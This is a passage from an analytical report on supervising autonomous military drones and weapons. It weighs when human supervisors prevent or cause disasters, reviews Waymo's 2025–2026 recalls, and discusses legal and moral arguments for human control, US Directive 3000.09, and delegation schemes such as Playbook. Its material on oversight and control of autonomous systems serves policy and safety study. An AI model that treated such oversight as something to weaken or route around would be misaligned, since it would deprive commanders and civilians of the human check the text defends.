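The supervisor must also do more good than harm when she steps in. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten in every 1,000 missions would end in disaster with the software alone. The supervisor notices eight of these in time and prevents six. She also sometimes overrides the software needlessly, and this causes two disasters that would not otherwise have happened. Her supervision therefore reduces the total from ten to six, which probably justifies her salary.

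Suppose better software reduces the ten to two. If she still rescues 60 per cent of the bad cases and still causes two disasters of her own, there will be 2.8 disasters with her and two without her, so she is now a liability even though her performance has not changed. Designers could let her override the software only in situations that she or the software has flagged as unusual, but that depends on whether either can recognise them.

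Even when exceptions are rare, their timing matters to a person supervising several vehicles, who can easily manage ten in a week but not ten in the same minute. An enemy will try to cause many at once, and vehicles running identical software can also fail together without an attack. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, operating experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry suggests that faults shared by every copy of a program are the main cause of simultaneous failures, and the usual defence is to run differently designed systems side by side. A fleet of identical drones is the cheapest kind to buy and maintain, but it lacks that defence.

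### What driverless cars did in unfamiliar conditions

Armed forces publish little about how their autonomous vehicles handle unfamiliar situations. Driverless taxis are better documented publicly, because manufacturers file safety defect reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Waymo, a Google subsidiary with thousands of these taxis, filed several between December 2025 and November 2026.

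In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping.

The longest series of failures involved closed motorway lanes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The recall listing *Software may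 allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) gives 16 June as the start date for the correction.

The problem came back in the autumn, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software again (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California banned the company's cars from its motorways over incidents that included a car trying to drive past a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

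Cones, floods and traffic police are ordinary to a human driver, but the cars often seem to have detected something without correctly interpreting what it meant. A car that has detected a flood can request instructions from a person. A car that has failed to recognise a construction zone will not send a request, so a remote supervisor would have to spot the cones herself while watching the pictures from all her other cars. On 18 May she would have had to do this for seven cars.

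The record has serious limits as evidence about people and machines. Defect reports list failures and leave out the unfamiliar situations that the cars handled well. Two dozen wrong turns into closed lanes may be a low rate for thousands of taxis, and none of these reports compares it with the rate for human drivers at the same roadworks. Waymo says its cars make roads safer by reducing crashes that result from human impairment, distraction or error, which could be true even if the cars are worse than people at roadworks.

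War would also rule out the easiest remedy, which is to keep vehicles out of conditions they handle badly, because an army that did this would show its enemy when to attack. Waymo could use this remedy for its taxis. NHTSA recorded that the company tightened the weather restrictions on its service and updated its maps while its engineers worked on the flooding problem. In November, Waymo suspended motorway driving nationwide.

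### The case for leaving the person out

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, cite an analysis that found human causes in most mishaps with uninhabited aircraft from 1994 to 2003. They also give an accident rate of 9.31 per 100,000 flying hours for the US Air Force's three largest uninhabited aircraft, more than three times the average for its whole fleet. They expect vehicles to improve vastly while supervisors' attention and memory stay the same. On this view, the vehicles will compare more favourably with their supervisors each year.

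These figures do not settle whether supervisors help. Accident records include the crashes people caused but omit those they prevented, and the accident rates compare uninhabited aircraft with the rest of the Air Force. To find out, we would need to compare the same aircraft on the same missions with and without supervisors.

The Defense Science Board's 2012 study concluded that the American services were making too little use of proven automation, including automatic take-off and landing, route-following and returning to base after losing contact. It attributed many of the difficulties to poor design. But it also held that humans supervise every autonomous system at some level, and it warned that current designs were brittle. An algorithm is optimal only for situations that its designers have fully modelled, and a system that follows its plan efficiently may not detect that the plan no longer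 fits. The study gives good reason to take the pilot out of routine flying, which supervisory control also does.

By its second study, in 2016, the Board had come to hope for machines that infer a commander's intent and deal with situations that neither designer nor operator foresaw. If such machines arrive, Taylor's contrast largely disappears. The Board also wanted people to be able to tell whether a system was still within its "envelope of competence", the range of conditions it can handle, and to act if it was not.

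Software could do part of the supervisor's job. Grosvenor and colleagues propose an independent layer that checks every consequential action against hard limits before it is carried out, and they have used their system to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Such a check is far quicker than a person and isn't affected by boredom. It works well for limits that can be written down in advance, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. A rule against treating refugees as an attacking column is much harder to write down, and a learned model that tried to apply it could have blind spots of its own. Grosvenor and colleagues therefore keep a human with the authority to override, and they find the same requirement in guidance and research on nuclear power, aviation and spacecraft, though some of that guidance is still in draft.

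We think the most serious objection is about overall harm to civilians. If fully autonomous aircraft harmed fewer civilians per mission than supervised ones, the practical argument would favour removing the supervisor, even if the remaining errors were ones that no human would make. Anyone who still wanted to keep her would have to rely on law or ethics rather than on the unpredictability of missions.

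### Does better AI shrink the set of surprises?

Software should improve on a fixed task, because engineers can correct the failures they find and an update reaches the whole fleet at once, while every human driver has to learn separately. It can also improve on unfamiliar inputs. Grosvenor and colleagues tested their software on setting up airflow simulations for aircraft shapes it had never seen, and raised the share that ran successfully from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent of 100 cases. The cars, however, were still entering closed lanes months after the June correction.

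But tasks rarely stay fixed. The 2012 study observed that new capability encourages commanders to operate near its limits, as when demand for orbits outgrew the original plan. Waymo described its recalls as part of expanding into "more complex driving environments". Every such expansion brings conditions that the earlier record barely covers. Enemies also adapt. Once the software can recognise a painted decoy, they will stop painting decoys and look for another weakness, and they need to find only one.

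Better AI probably reduces the range of surprises on familiar missions, but changes which surprises occur on new or contested ones. A supply run along a guarded road may soon need no supervisor, if it needs one now. The case for a supervisor is stronger in the first week against an enemy with unknown jammers, provided that she has time to act and a source of information besides the software's own labels.

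A trial could test the value of a human supervisor. Testers would run the same mission with and without her, adding surprises that a separate team had invented and kept secret from the developers. They would count the disasters she prevented and those she caused. Repeating the trial after each major software release would show whether her contribution was shrinking, and on which missions.

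## Why decisions to use force are kept with people

Even if a trial found that the supervisor no longer prevents any disasters on some missions, many people would still want her to decide whether an armed aircraft fires. Some would cite the law, others accountability, the morality of killing or the principles of military command. Debates about "human control" tend to mix these four arguments, although they imply different roles for her. For example, if the aim is to have someone to blame, her signature might be enough, but she has to look at the target if killing is acceptable only when someone understands what it means.

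### Duties under the laws of war

The main rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has not ratified, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and their property, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Article 57 assigns the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The legal argument for keeping these decisions with people is that those words refer to people, because a machine cannot have a legal duty.

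Weighing harm against advantage is the hardest of these tasks to hand over to software. Suppose a lorry full of shells has stopped beside a clinic. Software can estimate how many patients are within the blast radius. But the value of destroying the shells depends on whether the enemy's guns will fire tonight or have already withdrawn, and on what the commander plans to do tomorrow. The law has no formula for weighing that value against the harm to patients, and leaves the decision to the judgement of a reasonable commander.

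This is a good reason for a person to make the judgement, but it does not settle when she must make it. An officer who orders artillery fire on a crossroads weighs the harm before the guns fire and cannot call a shell back afterwards. Likewise, a supervisor can judge a drone attack an hour ahead if the facts she relied on will stay true for that hour. They might stay true on an empty stretch of sea, but probably not on a market road. The legal argument therefore limits how long an approval can last and how large an area it can cover, without requiring a separate approval for every shot. The duty to call off an attack also makes it hard to justify giving her no way to stop one when she has a working link and can see the target.

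### Arkin and the frightened soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until the target is clearly identified, and it does not act out of panic or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks every intended use of force against coded rules and blocks any that would break them.

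Arkin claimed only that such machines could do better than people, not that they would be perfect. This is an empirical claim, and machines' lack of feelings does not refute it.

However, Arkin compares robots with soldiers under fire, and the supervisor is not under fire. With no crew aboard the aircraft, she already has much of the advantage he attributes to robots, because she too can wait and risk losing the aircraft. She may still be tired, prejudiced or angry about casualties among the troops she supports, but we can learn little from a survey of infantry in Iraq about how often this leads a remote supervisor to break the law.

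The governor also depends on data from the rest of the software. If the vision system labels refugees as an attacking column, the strike may pass every check. Using a governor doesn't require removing the supervisor, since the aircraft could be designed to fire only when the governor permits it and the supervisor approves. If each wrongly blocks one lawful strike in ten, independently of the other, 81 of every 100 lawful strikes go ahead. A commander will see the other 19 as a drawback, and has to weigh them against the unlawful strikes that only one of the two would have caught.

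If attacks by unsupervised aircraft were unlawful less often than attacks by supervised ones on the same missions, the legal argument for human supervision would be much weaker, since these rules exist largely to protect civilians. Whoever sent the aircraft would still have to judge beforehand whether the attack was lawful.

### Who answers for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the accountability argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make such mistakes. The commander did not choose those victims and could not have predicted that the weapon would. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons is wrong.

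We think this conclusion is too strong, because there are several ways to answer for a death. A state owes reparation for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, whatever weapon they used. Investigators can also explain a death without convicting anyone, if the system kept records. The gap exists mainly in criminal law, where courts generally require proof of intent or knowledge. An officer who sent a well-tested weapon that failed in an unforeseeable way would probably be acquitted, as would a pilot whose guided bomb had a broken fin. But if autonomous weapons fail in unforeseeable ways far more often than bombs do, there will be many more deaths for which no one is criminally responsible.

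Requiring human approval closes that gap in responsibility only formally if the person approving had no real choice. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. A supervisor who has eight seconds to decide and a label reading "hostile vehicle" is in this position. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to refuse. If she did not, it is fairer to hold the officer who approved the arrangement responsible.

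The accountability argument therefore supports good records and a named person with real authority more than it supports having a person approve each shot. A draft defence bill that the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 goes some way towards this. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records would help an investigator whether or not anyone had approved the shot.

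### Understanding what it means to kill

The moral argument is that a decision to kill should be made by someone who understands what it means. Taylor's 2006 paper, discussed earlier, reports remarks to this effect by Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, who commanded British forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software that fires when a score passes a threshold does not have this understanding, even if its answer is correct.

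Many of us would object to a court that let software pass death sentences, even if it made fewer errors than judges, although someone who cares only about consequences will reply that the victim is dead either way. The argument also has a practical side. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), collected accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot, in one case because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. These enemies were lawful targets, so Arkin's governor, which blocks unlawful shots, would not have blocked these.

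A supervisor at a screen hundreds of kilometres away is not necessarily as detached as a machine. A Predator crew could watch one man for days and see him with his children before a strike, which is more than most artillery crews learn about the people they kill. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 1,000 US Air Force drone operators and found that about 4 per cent reported serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Although these operators were a small minority, their symptoms suggest that remote killing affects at least some of the people who do it.

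Adding vehicles weakens this defence. A supervisor who divides her attention evenly among 12 aircraft has five minutes an hour for each, and she may first see the man when the software proposes a strike. She would then know much less about him than the Predator crew did. For anyone who accepts the moral argument for keeping her, the number of vehicles per operator matters as well as her power to approve a strike.

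The argument also cannot depend on her seeing every victim, because then most artillery fire would be wrong too. We think it is most persuasive when the target is a person, and weak when the target is an incoming missile or a drone.

### Responsibility stays with the commander

Armed forces teach that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. A ship's captain may go to bed and leave a junior officer in charge, but she is still responsible for a collision. By the same principle, a commander who authorizes software to choose a target remains responsible for the choice.

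This argument permits the most autonomy of the four. It requires the commander to know what the weapon can do, set its limits and accept the result, all of which she can do before launch. Apart from the problem of giving authority in advance, critics point out that software, unlike a junior officer, cannot refuse an unlawful order or go to prison for obeying one.

Running many vehicles from one station removes some of the people who could object to a bad order. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small attack drone as involving three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to strike. If one supervisor launches 12 drones through software, there are no pilots to object if her order is a bad one.

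The principle of command can also be used to argue against restrictions on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which refers to "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command" and orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Earlier that year, the AI company Anthropic had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions. If commanders are responsible for the use of force, it is natural for them to object to a supplier deciding which weapons they use. However, leaving the decision to commanders does not ensure that they will decide well.

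### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. This is a looser standard than requiring a human in the loop for every shot, and people inside the Pentagon have confused the two. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many colleagues believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Lawfare explains that the directive determines which weapons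 need an additional review, and does not ban or permit any type of weapon.

The need for review depends mainly on who selects the target. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, and may choose when to fire. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so an aircraft that fires unless the supervisor objects (level 6 on Sheridan's scale) is autonomous.

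Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. Supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles, crewed or uninhabited, are exempt if they select only equipment, not people, as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019, seven years after the review was introduced, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

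Neither version defines "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association (2023) made a similar criticism. Paul Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS (2023), noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), American officials chose "judgment" over "control" because "control" could imply that a weapon needs constant human input, which they considered too restrictive. A US delegation to the UN talks argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation. Both points are sound, because a supervisor who carefully limits where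 and when a weapon may fire can exercise more judgement than one who approves 50 strikes without looking.

The American wording is weak because an outsider cannot tell when a weapon fails to meet it. Other parts of the directive are easier to check. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. These rules bind only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that they do not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad.

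### The revision ordered in 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer version.

The memorandum gives little sign of how much human involvement the new version should require. The White House wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor them and take corrective action. Having a human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The section on accountability holds commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but does not discuss who is responsible for a mistaken killing.

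The Senate committee's draft is more specific. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that requires: supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that permits manual control, and enough data for the people in charge to monitor the system. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's support for lethal autonomy, and a supervisor with a veto could meet most of its requirements. As a committee text, it could still change before becoming law.

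### Britain, China and the Red Cross

In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". As with the American standard, the involvement required depends on the weapon and the setting, and the government decides what is appropriate. The British policy presents this as a limit on which weapons are acceptable, while the American directive makes it a design requirement.

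China has called for a ban on only a narrow category of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics of these weapons, including that no human intervenes at any point in the task, that the weapon cannot be stopped once started, and that it can evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count, adding an off switch would exclude it. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones along similar lines. An armed aircraft that fires unless the supervisor objects could well be acceptable under that proposal.

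The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has asked for much more since 2021. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time. The ban on targeting people fits the moral argument, while the other limits fit the legal one because they keep conditions close to those the commander judged.

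The Red Cross position is the easiest of the four to apply to a group of vehicles. A supervisor, an engineer and an investigator would all understand a limit of two hours, ten square kilometres and three strikes in the same way, but they would probably interpret "appropriate" differently.

### The UN talks and the US-Chinese understanding

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they gave an expert group until the end of 2026 to draw up elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even if the group agrees on the elements, they will not restrict any weapon until governments turn them into rules and accept those rules.

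The United States and China reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not cover other weapons and included no means of verification.

A promise to keep humans involved in every decision to use force would go further, but it could still require little of the two governments, because an officer who sends out 100 drones with a general order to attack is involved in the decision. A stricter promise would be hard to verify. A single software setting can determine whether a drone waits for approval or fires unless someone objects, and the drone would look the same from outside either way.

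### What one approval covers

An approval normally covers one strike when there is one aircraft with one missile, but with a group the supervisor might approve a target, a vehicle or a whole mission. Under the Department of Defense's definition, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as every tank of one model, does not count as one. The table applies our reading of the 2023 text to invented orders.

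| The supervisor's order | Type of weapon | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Strike this tank" | Semi-autonomous | One target and its surroundings |
| "Strike the five tanks in that formation" | Semi-autonomous, even if software decides which aircraft strikes which tank | The whole formation and the combined harm |
| "Aircraft 4 may fire at tanks it finds" | Autonomous | Everything aircraft 4 might mistake for a tank |
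| "Shoot down drones that attack our aircraft" | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review if she supervises | Whether anything else could look like an attacking drone |
| "Destroy enemy armour in the valley before dark" | Autonomous | Every place and situation the group may meet before dark |

One approval can therefore cover several targets and vehicles without making the weapon autonomous, as long as she has selected the actual group of targets. If she approves a vehicle instead, as in the third order, she does not know from that approval what it will hit.

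Even a discrete group can change after the operator approves it. Suppose she selects five military lorries on a public road, and civilian vehicles join them at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that none has joined is about 82 per cent after two minutes, but only 14 per cent after 20. An approval that was sound when she gave it may soon cover people she never saw. The approval should expire after a set time, or as soon as the software detects that the group has changed, although we would not rely on detection alone.

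Strikes that each seem acceptable can also be too dangerous together. Suppose five aircraft attack five lorries parked around a clinic, and each missile has an independent 10 per cent chance of hitting the clinic. The chance that at least one hits it is 41 per cent. If each aircraft checks only its own missile against a limit of 15 per cent, all five will pass. Somebody has to judge the attack as a whole, and the supervisor can do so only if her display shows the combined risk.

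If the software that coordinates the group assigns each drone a target, no operator has selected those targets. An official looking at a single drone might still call it semi-autonomous, because it attacks only what it has been told to attack. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. We agree, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, and an explicit definition would make it harder to argue that the directive doesn't cover the coordinating software. The existing test could already cover this case, though, if officials applied it to the whole group.

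Accounts of the Swarm Forge experiment conflict over whether the leader drone or a human operator picked out the tanks. Both could be true if the drone found the tanks and the operator then selected them for attack. A weapon entering service that worked this way would be semi-autonomous. If the drone selected the tanks and nobody confirmed them, the weapon would be autonomous, although video of the strike might look the same.

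When targets may contain people, we think each approval should cover only targets that the supervisor has examined and should last only a short time. She should also consider the combined harm of striking them. She can safely approve a broader order against incoming drones over open sea. The narrower rule limits how much force she can direct, however many aircraft she has. If she needs two minutes to examine each proposed strike, she can decide on 30 an hour, but twelve armed aircraft that each propose a strike every ten minutes would send her 72 an hour.

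## How a supervisor hands work to vehicles

A supervisor has time to examine every proposed strike only if she hands over most of her other work. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a chapter written for a NATO report, defines delegation as giving a subordinate a task, some resources, and some authority to decide how to do it.

In the border example, the supervisor might say, "Watch the northern road until dusk with aircraft 1 and 2. Choose your own routes, but ask me before you cross the river." The task is to watch the road, the resources are two aircraft, and the authority is to choose any route that doesn't cross the river. If she made every route decision herself, she would save no work. Miller therefore holds that delegation helps only when the supervisor hands over some authority.

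### Why one level of automation is not enough

Sheridan's ten levels describe how much say the supervisor has, but not which decisions she has a say in. Suppose one control station requires her approval for every waypoint, while another requires it for a plan covering the whole afternoon. Both work at level 5, because both need her consent before acting. But if each of her four aircraft reaches a waypoint every three minutes, the first station will interrupt her 80 times an hour.

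Other critics would drop the levels. The Defense Science Board's 2012 study recommended that the Pentagon stop using them to define autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), lists the usefulness of levels as a myth, partly because what a machine can do unaided depends on the task and the situation. We think the scale is still useful for a single specific decision, such as the release of a missile.

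### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens tried to repair the scale in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. In the border example, the stages would be:

- information acquisition, such as pointing the cameras and collecting the video;
- information analysis, such as estimating where a lorry is heading;
- decision selection, such as choosing which aircraft should follow it;
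- action implementation, such as flying that aircraft there.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, applied the model to military command. They recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but only a moderate level for making decisions, unless somebody can guarantee that the software is always right. Their main evidence was an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007), in which people picked out the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to attack it.

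One version of the software listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, along with facts such as the distance between them. The other versions also rated the pairings, and either ranked them all, showed the top three, or showed only the best one. The ratings were correct 80 per cent of the time for some participants and 60 per cent for others.

When the software was right, its judgements improved people's accuracy more than the plain list did, and giving the single best choice helped most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of judgement, but not with the plain list. Accuracy fell further with the software that was right 80 per cent of the time, presumably because people had more reason to rely on it.

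The effect of the ranked list is the most surprising part of this result. The list hid no options and left the choice to the person, so it would count as a low level of automation, yet its order was enough to mislead people. A designer who wants the supervisor's own judgement about a target should therefore be wary of sorting the candidates. The simulation contained no uninhabited vehicles, but an earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

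Some systems depart from the recommended pattern. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles, has fairly high automation of both information and decisions but keeps a person in control of the final action. This arrangement may suit missile defence, but it would be harder to justify for an uninhabited lorry.

### Subtasks with their own settings

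Dividing automation into four stages is still too coarse for many purposes. For example, "high automation of information acquisition" could mean that the software steers the cameras, or that it chooses which roads to photograph and sends aircraft there. Miller regards the stages as rough groups of tasks and replaces them with a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks.

Miller's example is a task called "Overfly target": getting an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to photograph it. The subtasks are getting airborne, flying to the target, taking the photographs, and a final step after that. Flying to the target is further divided into flying from one waypoint to the next. The automation can have a different degree of authority for each subtask. In one illustration, it needs approval to get an aircraft airborne, has full authority to choose the route, and can only recommend how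 to take the photographs.

Delegation can then grow in three directions, which Miller calls abstraction, aggregation and authority.

Abstraction is how high in the hierarchy the task sits. "Overfly target" is more abstract than "fly to this waypoint", so it leaves more decisions to the subordinate. Aggregation is how much equipment the subordinate may use, from one camera to a whole group of aircraft. Authority is how freely the subordinate may decide, and Miller divides it into seven levels. The table lists these beside roughly equivalent levels on Sheridan's scale.

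| Miller's level | What the subordinate may do | Nearest level on Sheridan's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | 10 |
| Inform | Decide and act, then report | 7 |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in | 6 |
| Approval | Make a plan, then wait for permission to carry it out | 5 |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan, while the supervisor decides what to do and who does it | 4 |
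| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's own planning and criticise it | No clear match |
| None | Nothing, because the supervisor has kept the task | 1 |

"Monitor" is a useful addition. The person makes the plan, and the machine only warns of faults, such as a route that needs more fuel than the vehicle has. Since the machine offers no plan, the person has nothing to copy, which might avoid some of the harm that Rovira and colleagues found.

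A supervisor sets authority over a task separately from authority over equipment. Miller gives the example of a subordinate who may use the company's own aircraft freely but has to ask before using one that belongs to the battalion, the larger unit above it. A full description of a delegation therefore has to include the task, the authority over the task, the equipment, and the authority over the equipment.

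A separate level for each subtask is more precise than a single number, but takes more work to set and remember. A play with ten subtasks and seven possible levels for each has 7^10 combinations, or more than 280 million. That is too many to choose among during a mission, so the scheme needs sensible defaults. Miller suggests setting some of them by policy. Under the rules of engagement in his example, a human must always approve the release of a weapon, so the automation can never have a level above "Approval" for any task that includes weapon release.

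### Plays

Defaults are easiest to supply in a play, which is a named, prepared plan that the supervisor can call up and adjust. The term comes from team sports, where a coach can call a play in a word or two because the players have already learned it. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype called Playbook for planning missions with several uninhabited combat aircraft.

A supervisor using the prototype might choose "Airfield Denial", a mission to stop an enemy from using an airfield. The software had a template for this mission, consisting of flights in and out, an attack, and possibly an earlier attack on air defences. The supervisor had to supply the target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point. She could then let a planning program choose the aircraft and routes, or specify as much of the plan as she liked, down to individual waypoints. A workable plan for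 several aircraft took as few as five selections.

The planner also had to report when it could not produce a workable plan, for instance because the target was too far away for the aircraft's fuel. This duty to report back runs through all five kinds of instruction that Miller distinguishes, except for general priorities:

- a goal to reach by any means available;
- a plan to follow;
- actions or situations to avoid;
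- actions or situations that the plan must include;
- priorities that tell the subordinate which outcomes are better.

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when circumstances change. If a lorry leaves the search area, aircraft that the supervisor has ordered to find it should search elsewhere, while aircraft ordered to fly a certain search pattern should keep flying it. Playbook handled plans and required actions, and Miller expected it to handle goals and prohibitions with some modifications. Miller built a separate system for priorities, which divided radio capacity on a battlefield network.

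Miller and Parasuraman argue in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007) that for a play to work, the supervisor and her subordinates must share one model of the tasks and how they fit together. If "follow" includes flying low over a village in the software's model but not in hers, she will quickly order a flight she did not intend.

### One play with four aircraft

Suppose the supervisor over the border receives a report that a lorry carrying rockets left a village 15 minutes ago. She calls up an invented play named "Find and follow", which has these settings:

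| Part of the play | What she specifies | What the software fills in | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | Height limits and no-fly zones | Speed, turns and avoidance of other aircraft | Full |
| Searching the roads | The village and the time of departure | Search patterns, and changes to them | Override, with 20 seconds to object |
| Recognising the lorry | A description | Possible matches in the video | Recommend |
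| Following it | For how long and from what distance | Which aircraft follows, and when another takes over | Approval for the plan, then Override for small changes |
| Using aircraft 4 for the search | Nothing unless the software asks | A reason for needing it | Approval |
| Releasing the missile | A target that she has examined | The flight path and aiming | Approval, separately for each strike |

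The supervisor asks for the lorry to be followed for two hours once an aircraft finds it. The planner starts the search at once, because searching needs no approval. Ten minutes later, aircraft 2 sends a picture of a likely match, and she confirms that it is the right lorry.

Following the lorry for two hours is harder because neither aircraft 1 nor aircraft 2 can do it alone. Aircraft 2 is overhead but has to turn for home in 70 minutes. Aircraft 1 can stay out for another 150 minutes but needs 40 minutes to get there. The planner therefore proposes that aircraft 2 follow the lorry for the first hour and aircraft 1 for the second. Aircraft 1 would leave its own roads after 20 minutes, and aircraft 3 would then cover them as well as its own, passing each road about half as often.

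This plan goes to the supervisor for approval because the choice depends on how much those roads matter, and she may be the only one who knows a convoy is due on one of them. She might accept the plan, shorten the pursuit to an hour, or release aircraft 4.

She can change much of this midway. When the lorry stops under trees, she takes over the camera on aircraft 2 while the autopilot keeps flying. When a patrol reports gunfire to the east, she adds a no-fly zone and the planner changes the handover. If the search software starts proposing bad routes, she lowers its authority from Override to Approval. She can also cancel the play, which sends the aircraft back to their previous search areas.

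*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes this mixture as a third way of controlling a team. A supervisor can give each robot its own task and then adjust the timing between them, call a play for the whole team, or start with a play and reassign individual robots when the play no longer fits. But an exception for one vehicle can spoil the plan for the others. If the supervisor sends aircraft 1 east to look at the gunfire, aircraft 2 will have no relief after an hour. The planner has to detect this gap and either revise the plan or alert her.

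Changing a plan in flight was also the part of Playbook that Miller had not finished. The prototype made plans before a mission. One difficulty he mentions is that "Airfield Denial" begins with take-off, which makes no sense for an aircraft that is already circling.

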